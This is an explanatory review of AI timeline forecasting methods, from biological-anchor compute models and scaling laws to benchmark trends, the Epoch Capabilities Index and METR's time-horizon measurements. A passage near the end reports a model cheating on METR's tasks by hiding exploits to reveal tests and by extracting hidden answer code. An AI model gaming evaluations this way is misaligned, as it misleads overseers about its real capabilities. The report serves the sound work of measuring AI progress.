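The second change rests on a guess about existing systems. Crox estimated that the best AI of late 2024, trained with about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's curve then puts full automation at 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a 5,000th of the original requirement. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible, admitted that the figure was hard to support with evidence, and warned that a value such as 0.25% or 15% would change the forecast substantially. Judgment therefore accounts for about half the shift from 2040 to 2030, and measurements account for the rest.

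Events have not confirmed the new date. Alexander notes that 2030 "matches the current vibes", meaning what well-informed people now expect, but those people have seen the same data that Crox used, so their agreement is weak support. Crox's better inputs also don't test the model's main assumption, that a given amount of effective compute is enough to automate a given share of work. Crox improved the model's score on the second of the six tests but did not change its score on the third.

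Davidson's central scenario includes nearer-term predictions that AI can automate at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027. His aggressive scenario reaches 100% by the end of 2026. Checking these predictions would require an agreed way to measure the automated share, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research still vary widely. The reviewer of Davidson's report had asked for early, surprising predictions like these, and also suggested a backtest that starts the model in 2012 and checks its forecast of the following decade, though Davidson probably chose his inputs partly to fit those years. A review by Sarma and colleagues found that compute models now centre on the 2030s, and lists independent validation as something the field still lacks.

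### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra had warned readers about her estimate of algorithmic progress, the input that proved wrong. In a passage Alexander quotes, she wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this than on any other part of the model.

Cotra's main source was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown (2020). They retrained six models from 2012 to 2019 and counted the computation each needed to match the best classifier of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less than the original, and the requirement had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7x improvement each year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a simple benchmark but cannot yet test whether a new algorithm reduces the computation needed for transformative AI. Transformative AI might also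 require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment from 1.7x to 1.3x explains only about a third of the gap between her rate and the measured 3x, and the rest was already in the data. Alexander cites later research that found the apparent speed of progress differs by an order of magnitude between tasks. Researchers had already made most of the simple improvements on easy tasks, while frontier models still had much more room to improve.

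The reviewer suggested a reason the figure might depend on scale. The usual definition of effective compute assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale. But in one set of experiments, transformers, the design behind today's language models, improved faster with added compute than the older design they replaced. To match a transformer, the older design needed compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 1.18. Over the 12 orders of magnitude between the models of the time and Davidson's AGI, the extra 0.18 in the exponent would increase the transformer's advantage by a factor of 10^(12 × 0.18), or about 150. Measuring the gain on small models would therefore underestimate it at AGI scale by that factor. With three such advances, the error would be several millionfold. The reviewer was extrapolating from one pair of designs far beyond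 the tested range, but identified the doubtful input and the direction of the error.

More research has not much narrowed the range of estimates of algorithmic progress. Davidson mentions an Epoch AI analysis that found a doubling every 10 months for image classifiers, or 2.3x a year, where Hernandez and Brown had found 1.7x. Crox and Alexander use an estimate of 3x. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated algorithmic progress at about 6x a year, with a range from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

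Combined with 3.6x growth in physical compute, those figures would close Cotra's gap of 12 orders of magnitude in about 22 years at 1x, nine years at 6x and just over five years at 50x. Uncertainty about this one input spreads the date over about 16 years, even if the requirement is known. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra's distribution for the requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, which adds another 19 years of spread at 10.7x growth a year.

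### Objections and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, rejected the whole method in 2021. By Alexander's account, he had little faith in the biological anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Someone in 1900 could not have built an aeroplane by spending more on existing methods, but by 1920 the methods had changed. He also argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so the median forecast had to be earlier.

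Cotra partly agreed. According to Epoch AI's summary, she thought the model understates the chance of transformative AI in later decades, because by then researchers will probably have found ways to build it that don't depend on scaling up 2020 algorithms. She also thought it overstates the chance in the near term, when regulation or other unforeseen obstacles could cause delays.

So far AI has improved along the path that Cotra described. Alexander sees one candidate for a new paradigm, the 2024 models that spend more computation on working through each answer, but considers the change too small to count. The reviewer of Davidson's report might disagree, having argued that getting a model to reason step by step is a qualitative advance that measures of algorithmic efficiency miss. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, at least judging by current forecasts, but because of faster progress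 within the existing paradigm. He gave no date of his own to compare with Cotra's.

A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist objected that Bio Anchors was an elaborate model that rested essentially on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, even an absurdly large requirement eventually becomes affordable. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions and that the model is useful once they are accepted.

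The objection was reasonable at the time but matters less now because the growth rates are higher. With Cotra's rates, removing the fall in the price of computation would lengthen the wait for 12 orders of magnitude from about 30 years to 44. At 10.7x a year, the same change would add only about a year and a half. Nostalgebraist also argued more broadly that an apparently complex model can depend on one or two weakly supported inputs, such as algorithmic progress. Alexander concedes that algorithmic progress "turned out to be where all the action was".

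The anchors attracted much of the criticism but had surprisingly little effect on the forecast. Alexander considers a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days the most plausible anchor, and says that using it alone barely changes the forecast because the higher and lower anchors cancel out. He isn't sure whether Cotra's weighting was sound or lucky.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought Cotra's model was overconfident. Cotra gave the compute requirement a wide distribution but used fixed values for the fall in prices and the rate of algorithmic progress. If she had given equal chances to algorithmic progress of 1.3x and 3x a year, the constant-rate calculation above would have made 2050 and 2036 equally likely. Instead, her model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median. Davidson's 10,000 random runs partly fix this, but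 they reflect only the ranges he chose. His inputs implied that effective compute would grow 2.5x a year, less than a quarter of the measured rate.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticisms but defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The upper bound is more persuasive than the lower bound. Training a single enormous model is a brute-force approach, so any cleverer approach should succeed sooner, and the evolution anchor is an extreme estimate of what brute force could require. The lower bound depends on the growth rates as much as on biology, and Cotra's estimate of an 8% chance before 2030 assumed algorithmic progress less than half as fast as Epoch AI later measured.

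Alexander finds the episode encouraging for forecasting, since correcting one or two inputs would have produced a forecast that looked prescient six years later. Cotra also published tools that let readers change her assumptions, but in 2020 nobody knew which input was wrong or by how much. A reader who changed the wrong one could have ended up further from today's estimates.

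## Scaling laws and benchmark trends

Compute models assume that a given amount of effective compute produces a given level of ability. Researchers have tested a narrower version of this link many times by fitting *scaling laws*, which are curves that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. Developers fit such a curve to a series of small models and use it to estimate the error of a much larger model before training it.

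### Predicting loss

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Its *loss* is the average penalty for giving the actual next word a low probability. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a model that always gives that word a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a 25% chance has a loss of 1.39.

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls along predictable curves as models, datasets and compute grow. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the best use of a compute budget is to increase model size and data together, according to the short history in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026). Their formula is

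L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and dataset became, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from small training runs.

The best-known success of this method is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which uses a simpler version with compute C as the only input:

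L(C) = aC^b + c.

Here b is negative and c is the loss that more compute cannot remove. If each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss above c by 10%, a 10,000-fold increase would leave 0.9^4, or about 66%, of it.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy by fitting a scaling curve to models trained with at most a 10,000th of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results. Using models trained with at most a 1,000th of the compute, it also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises.

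Few AI forecasts have passed a test this clean, but the test was narrow. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code. It didn't publish GPT-4's size or its training compute, data or method, so outsiders can't reproduce the prediction. For HumanEval, it left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published a graph for one group and reported that the predictions for the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. Small models almost never solve the hardest problems, so success rates on those problems are very difficult to extrapolate, even though forecasters usually care most about tasks that today's models can't do.

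The company also knew how much compute it was about to use. A scaling law predicts the loss at a given amount of compute. Predicting when a model will reach that loss requires a separate forecast of when someone will use that much compute.

### From loss to task scores

A model's loss is a weak guide to what it can do, partly because many tasks require getting several steps right. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task 11% of the time. The completion rate rises to 35% at 90% per step and to 90% at 99% per step. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in performance on the whole task.

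Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing the metric can sometimes remove a sudden jump in benchmark scores. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the HumanEval success rate, which treats a rise from 0.1% to 1% as equal to a rise from 10% to 100%. This makes early progress visible, but someone deciding whether to use the model still needs to know how often it finishes the task. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that careful metrics don't make every task predictable.

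In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) identified a different problem with multiple-choice tests. The score depends on the probability a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. If its probability for the right answer rises from 30% to 40% while its probability for one wrong answer rises from 20% to 45%, the model has become better at predicting the correct text but now picks the wrong option.

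Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy or changed too little to fit a trend.

Small changes to the experiment also affected the results. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean trend in one study but moved up and down in another that used fewer answer choices and differed in other details. Measuring loss on different text could reverse which of two training datasets appeared better.

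The 39% describes the shapes of curves, not forecast error. Some tasks may look unpredictable only because the models tested were too similar. Lourie and colleagues found this with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, which showed no trend in one study but a clearer trend in another study whose models covered a wider range of losses. They also expect that better methods may overcome some of the difficulties.

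There has been some progress since. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 finding that loss corresponds closely to ability across models of different sizes and designs trained on the same data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a trained predictor with a mean error of about 2% across 66 tasks, compared with more than 3% for standard S-shaped curves. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also cites reliable predictions of accuracy from compute under controlled conditions.

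Forecasts of future frontier models can rarely assume that the training recipe will stay the same. Companies change their training data between models. They also put models through *post-training*, a later stage that teaches them to follow instructions or reason through problems, which can raise scores substantially without any change in the compute used for the first stage. A scaling law fitted to one recipe may therefore predict the next model poorly, even if it predicted larger models trained with the old recipe very well.

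### A benchmark forecast that came due

Forecasters can avoid these steps by extrapolating scores directly. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of doing this for the best models available at a given time.

The chosen method has two steps. First, it fits a straight line to the leading models' ratings by release date. These ratings, which work like chess ratings, come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Second, it uses an S-shaped curve to convert a rating into an expected benchmark score. The method assumes that ratings will keep rising at the same pace and that the relationship between ratings and scores will hold.

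In a backtest on 38 models and six benchmarks, predicting scores from release date gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. Using training compute instead raised the error to 19.7 points. Release date is a proxy for better algorithms as well as more compute, and it is public even when a company keeps its training compute secret. However, the backtest was short, with some test periods lasting only two months, and few of the models were at the frontier.

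The most testable forecast concerned SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by January 2026 the best score would be 87% with the most effective prompts and supporting software, and 54% with a simple set-up. The best Claude score that month appears to have been 80.9%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The evidence is a list of Claude's successive records by CodingFleet, a software vendor, which shows 87.6% as the next record, but the list is undated and relies on Anthropic's own figures.

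That puts the main forecast about six points too high, which is less than its typical error in the backtest. On the forecast's curve, six points at that level represent roughly three months of progress. Pimpale and colleagues had warned of the opposite error, that their forecast might be too low because it ignored models that use extra computation for reasoning. Checking the 54% figure would require running the same simple set-up on the models of January 2026.

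The forecast was that the best score would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. CodingFleet's list, in a review of a model released in June 2026, ends at 93.9%, so the best score probably reached 90% within the interval and not far from the central estimate. This is a good result for a forecast made about a year ahead, but it covers only one benchmark.

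The forecast for RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, shows how uncertain forecast dates can be. The central estimate for matching human experts was December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is wide enough to fit very different views of AI progress.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on one scale to follow progress after individual benchmarks saturate. Its authors work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the research. Epoch AI uses the approach in its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI).

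The method relies on models that have been tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose researchers test an old model and a newer one on an easy benchmark, then test the newer model and the latest one on a hard benchmark. The newer model's scores show how much harder the hard benchmark is, so researchers can compare the old and latest models even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

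The formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply its scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

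Ho and colleagues estimated these values from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations had a score. They chose the values that best fit the observed scores. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which also gives a range of plausible values for each model. The formula determines only the relative positions of models and benchmarks, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

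Ho and colleagues found that their overall scores predicted most benchmark results reasonably well, but a single score can't capture all of a model's strengths and weaknesses. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images.

### Testing the index as a forecast

The index has risen steadily enough recently to make a simple forecast possible. One edition gave GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December 2025, a score of 154.7. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-6 Astra began rolling out 266 days later, on 3 September 2026, so the forecast for that date is

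154.7 + 15 × 266/365 = 165.6.

Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 167, so the forecast was 1.4 points too low, or about five weeks of progress at that rate. The rate did not come from hindsight, since Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* had published a similar one, 15.5 points a year (90% interval 13 to 18), two days before GPT-5.2 Pro's release.

| Assumed points per year | Forecast for 3 September 2026 | Difference from 167 |
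|---|---|---|
| 8 (pace before April 2024) | 160.5 | 6.5 too low |
| 13 | 164.2 | 2.8 too low |
| 15 | 165.6 | 1.4 too low |
| 18 | 167.8 | 0.8 too high |

The exact size of the forecast error means little because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results arrive. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By early September, Epoch AI listed them at 162.48 and 161.71. GPT-5.2 Pro's score had risen from 154.7 to 155.07, which would raise the forecast to 166.0. These revisions are about as large as the error.

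A straight-line forecast is also accurate only while the pace stays the same. In April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo led with 127.6 points on the September 2026 scale. At the previous pace of about 8 points a year, the index would have reached GPT-5's score of 150 in early 2027. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about a year and a half sooner.

Ho and colleagues ran a backtest from September 2024, just as reasoning models were arriving, and their forecast for the next year was only slightly too low. Their trend line may have fared better because it included the improved models of mid-2024. They also tested whether they could use the index to detect a change of pace as it happened. In simulations with moderate noise, their method usually detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

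### Why the index gives no date for AGI

Using a forecast of the index to date AGI still requires a threshold score, and the choice of score can move the date by years. Epoch AI puts the recent trend at 14 points a year. At that rate, the index would rise from 167 to 180 by about August 2027 and to 220 by mid-2030, but there is no evidence that AGI corresponds to either score.

Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and converts it into expected scores on particular benchmarks. This can help forecast test results, but the tests leave out much of the work people do. Ho and colleagues note that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and often lack realism. They also tried relating capability scores to *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete, but called this interpretation fairly speculative.

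Equal steps on the scale may not represent equal gains in ability either. A forum post, *General capability*, compares the index to IQ, where the difference between 85 and 100 need not mean the same as the difference between 115 and 130. In both cases the statistical model determines the size of a point. The index can still predict benchmark scores, but a gain of a constant number of points a year is weak evidence that ability itself is improving at a constant rate.

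### How quickly benchmarks wear out

Two recent tests show how quickly even very hard benchmarks can lose their value.

FrontierMath Tier 4 contains FrontierMath's hardest problems. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and it then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after launch.

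ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently AI systems learn to operate in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best model scored 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026. In the foundation's later results, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

| Test | Date | Best score | Conditions |
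|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | original 50 problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | June 2026 | 88% | corrected set of 43 problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | 97.6% | corrected set of 43 problems |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | launch result |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.2% | verified result |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% | standard harness |
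| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 99.9% | harness with OpenAI's features |

The two September results for ARC-AGI-3 come from the same model on the same day, so the difference between them isn't progress over time. They used different *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tasks and manages its memory and tools. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which works the same way for every developer, and 99.9% with a harness that has context-management features designed by OpenAI.

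The FrontierMath scores also appear to come from two versions of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected version, released in June 2026 after a review found errors in 42% of problems across the whole collection. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the new version. CodingFleet lists a Tier 4 score of only 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version of the model, apparently on the original problems. Much of the difference may come from the corrections or from other changes in the testing conditions.

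Forecasting is especially hard when a benchmark is new. A score of 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 gave almost no indication of whether the next model would score 1% or 30%. After the July result, an S-shaped curve through the first two scores would have predicted about 60% to 66% for early September, close to the actual 62.7%. That calculation was made in hindsight and uses only two points, but it shows why scores in the middle of the scale are more informative than scores near the bottom.

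Even a single model can have several scores on the same test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) describes how the model's safety filters blocked some test questions. Evaluators could count these as failures or pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, found that the older model took over on about 8% of tasks.

### Contamination and faulty questions

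*Contamination* occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. The model can then score well through memorization. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and left the benchmark out of its reported results. Sarma and colleagues say researchers have documented contamination across widely used tests.

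Training on tasks similar to those in a benchmark raises scores without an equal gain in general ability, and developers may do this more as the benchmark becomes popular. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites evidence that such training can make performance look more predictable. A smooth trend in scores could therefore partly reflect this training.

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in Pimpale and colleagues' forecast, has faults that can distort scores in either direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports on an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. The company examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, which can make scores too low. It also found that leading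 models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, which can inflate them.

This makes the highest scores hard to interpret. The audit implies that at least 82 problems are faulty. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, so one that scored 93.9% must have passed at least 51 of the faulty problems. Its solutions may have been correct, since a faulty test can still accept some correct solutions, or it may have memorized the expected answers. The forecast of 90% by about March 2026 may therefore have been accurate about the score but a poor guide to when AI could fix that share of bugs.

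Sarma and colleagues recommend three ways to limit contamination: replacing questions every month, generating new ones each time the test runs, and strictly limiting access to a set of questions. Keeping questions secret can't stop a benchmark from becoming too easy, and it means fewer people can find mistakes in them. New questions prevent models from answering from memory but can change the test's difficulty, which makes scores harder to compare over time. To keep the trend usable, testers need to run enough of the same models on both the old and new questions to measure that change.

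## METR's time horizon

A benchmark trend breaks whenever a test stops being useful and a new one replaces it. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, partly avoids this problem by measuring difficulty in human working time, which puts easy and hard tests on one scale. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's chart of horizons by release date has been unusually influential. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies compete for the top score and investors search the chart for signs that the boom is fading.

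### How METR calculates it

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six of them, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a person less than a minute. Another 97 take between one minute and 30 hours, and the remaining seven are machine learning research problems rated at eight hours each.

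The first step is to time people on the tasks. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

Models then attempt each task about eight times, and every run counts as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

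P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, but with the logarithm of the model's 50% horizon, h, in place of its capability and the logarithm of the task's length, t, in place of the difficulty. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original time horizons for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.8, and the resulting curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

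The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against the models' release dates. Its slope gives the doubling time. For 12 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 (two seconds) to o3 in 2025 (110 minutes), Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, although people often take it to be the length of time an AI can work unattended. AI agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks, and an AI's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the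 rest.

### The measurements since 2023

In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which uses 228 tasks and re-estimates the time horizons of 14 models. Most of the values below come from that release, but those for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
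| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | not given |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

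In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and noted that values above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the result as "at least 16 hours".

The top of the interval is about three or four times the bottom for most of these models, but more than 12 times for Opus 4.6. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to tell where its ability ends, and Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest ones. Lee reports that METR's David Rein has warned that the result is extremely noisy. METR's February progress report (2026) had already described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

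METR has since published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), dated 20 November. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

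### How the date depends on the window

The time the trend takes to reach a target is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. Kwa and colleagues chose a target of 167 hours, a month of human work. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log2(167/16), or 3.4 doublings. The January release gives three doubling times, each fitted to a different set of models.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 16 to 167 hours |
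|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | 22 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | 15 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17x | 10 months |

Extrapolated from spring 2026, the fastest trend reaches a one-month horizon in early 2027 and the slowest in early 2028. A year earlier, Kwa and colleagues had used the long-run trend to make a central estimate of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They noted that the 2024–2025 trend would give a date of 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in that trend because it was based on only seven models.

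A short window shows a change of pace sooner but depends more on each model and on the choice of tasks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. When METR switched to the new tasks and testing software, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, while its estimate since 2019 did not change. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

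Part of the recent speed may also come from the time scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of that easier range during 2024, between GPT-4o at about six minutes and o1 at about 40. A trend line that starts in 2024 gives these easier gains the same weight as harder ones, so it may overstate how fast models will progress through longer tasks.

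Time horizons have so far grown faster than the long-run trend predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 207 days, the horizon would have reached about three hours by the release of Opus 4.6 a year later. At the rate Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 models alone, one doubling every 143 days, it would have reached a little over five hours. METR measured about 12 hours. The three-hour forecast is below the entire confidence interval for Opus 4.6, and the five-hour forecast is at the interval's lower end.

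Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors and now works at METR, made a similar mistake. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March she considered this much too conservative, because one more doubling from Opus 4.6 would reach her median with most of the year left (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Her forecast will be hard to score on the tasks she had in mind, because they cannot reliably measure a 24-hour horizon.

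METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Other forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before, an assumption that matters a great deal in the AI 2027 model.

### How far the measurements can be trusted

A mistake that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the date when the trend reaches a target but doesn't change the slope. If all the horizons were ten times too long, the trend would reach any target 3.3 doublings later, which is just under two years at 207 days per doubling. Kwa and colleagues rely on this when they express more confidence in the slope than in any single model's horizon. A mistake that grows or shrinks as tasks get longer is more serious because it also changes the slope.

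METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the human times for the rest. It also discards failed attempts, and people often fail more than half the time on the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the people and got a horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure too low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task.

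Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the group of people METR timed "exceedingly small" and biased, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, later tested part of the complaint about the sample by repeating the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. In every version, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would differ from the estimate.

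The time horizon has a better record on reproduction than most forecasting tools. METR publishes its data and code, and two outsiders have rebuilt the calculation and learned something from it. METR also found an error of its own, which it corrected in March 2026, in its *regularization*, the part of the fitting procedure that keeps curves from taking extreme shapes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) puts the effect on recent models' time horizons at up to 20%, which equals only about a month of growth at the fastest doubling time.

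Cheating by models has changed the estimates far more. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how such runs were treated. Counting them as failures gives a lower estimate than counting them as successes.

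The highest of these estimates is already past a working month. From the lowest, a working month is 3.9 doublings away, which would take between 11 months and just over two years at the doubling times above. The forecast date therefore depends more on the scoring rule than on the window. METR adds that the prompts in its test set-up can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate doesn't depend only on the model.

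### From test tasks to real work

Most employers would want better than even odds of success. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. Requiring 80% success therefore delays reaching any target horizon by two to two and a half doublings. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and a single faulty task could distort the result.

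The choice of person to compare with matters about as much. METR's testers came to each task with no background in the project. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors like these with METR's own staff on a handful of real problems in METR's code. The staff, who knew the code, were 5 to 18 times faster. One repair took a staff member five minutes and a contractor 81. The AI models performed as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the staff's times predicted. At that ratio, a 16-hour horizon corresponds to roughly one to three hours of work by someone who knows the project, though the comparison rests on very few problems.

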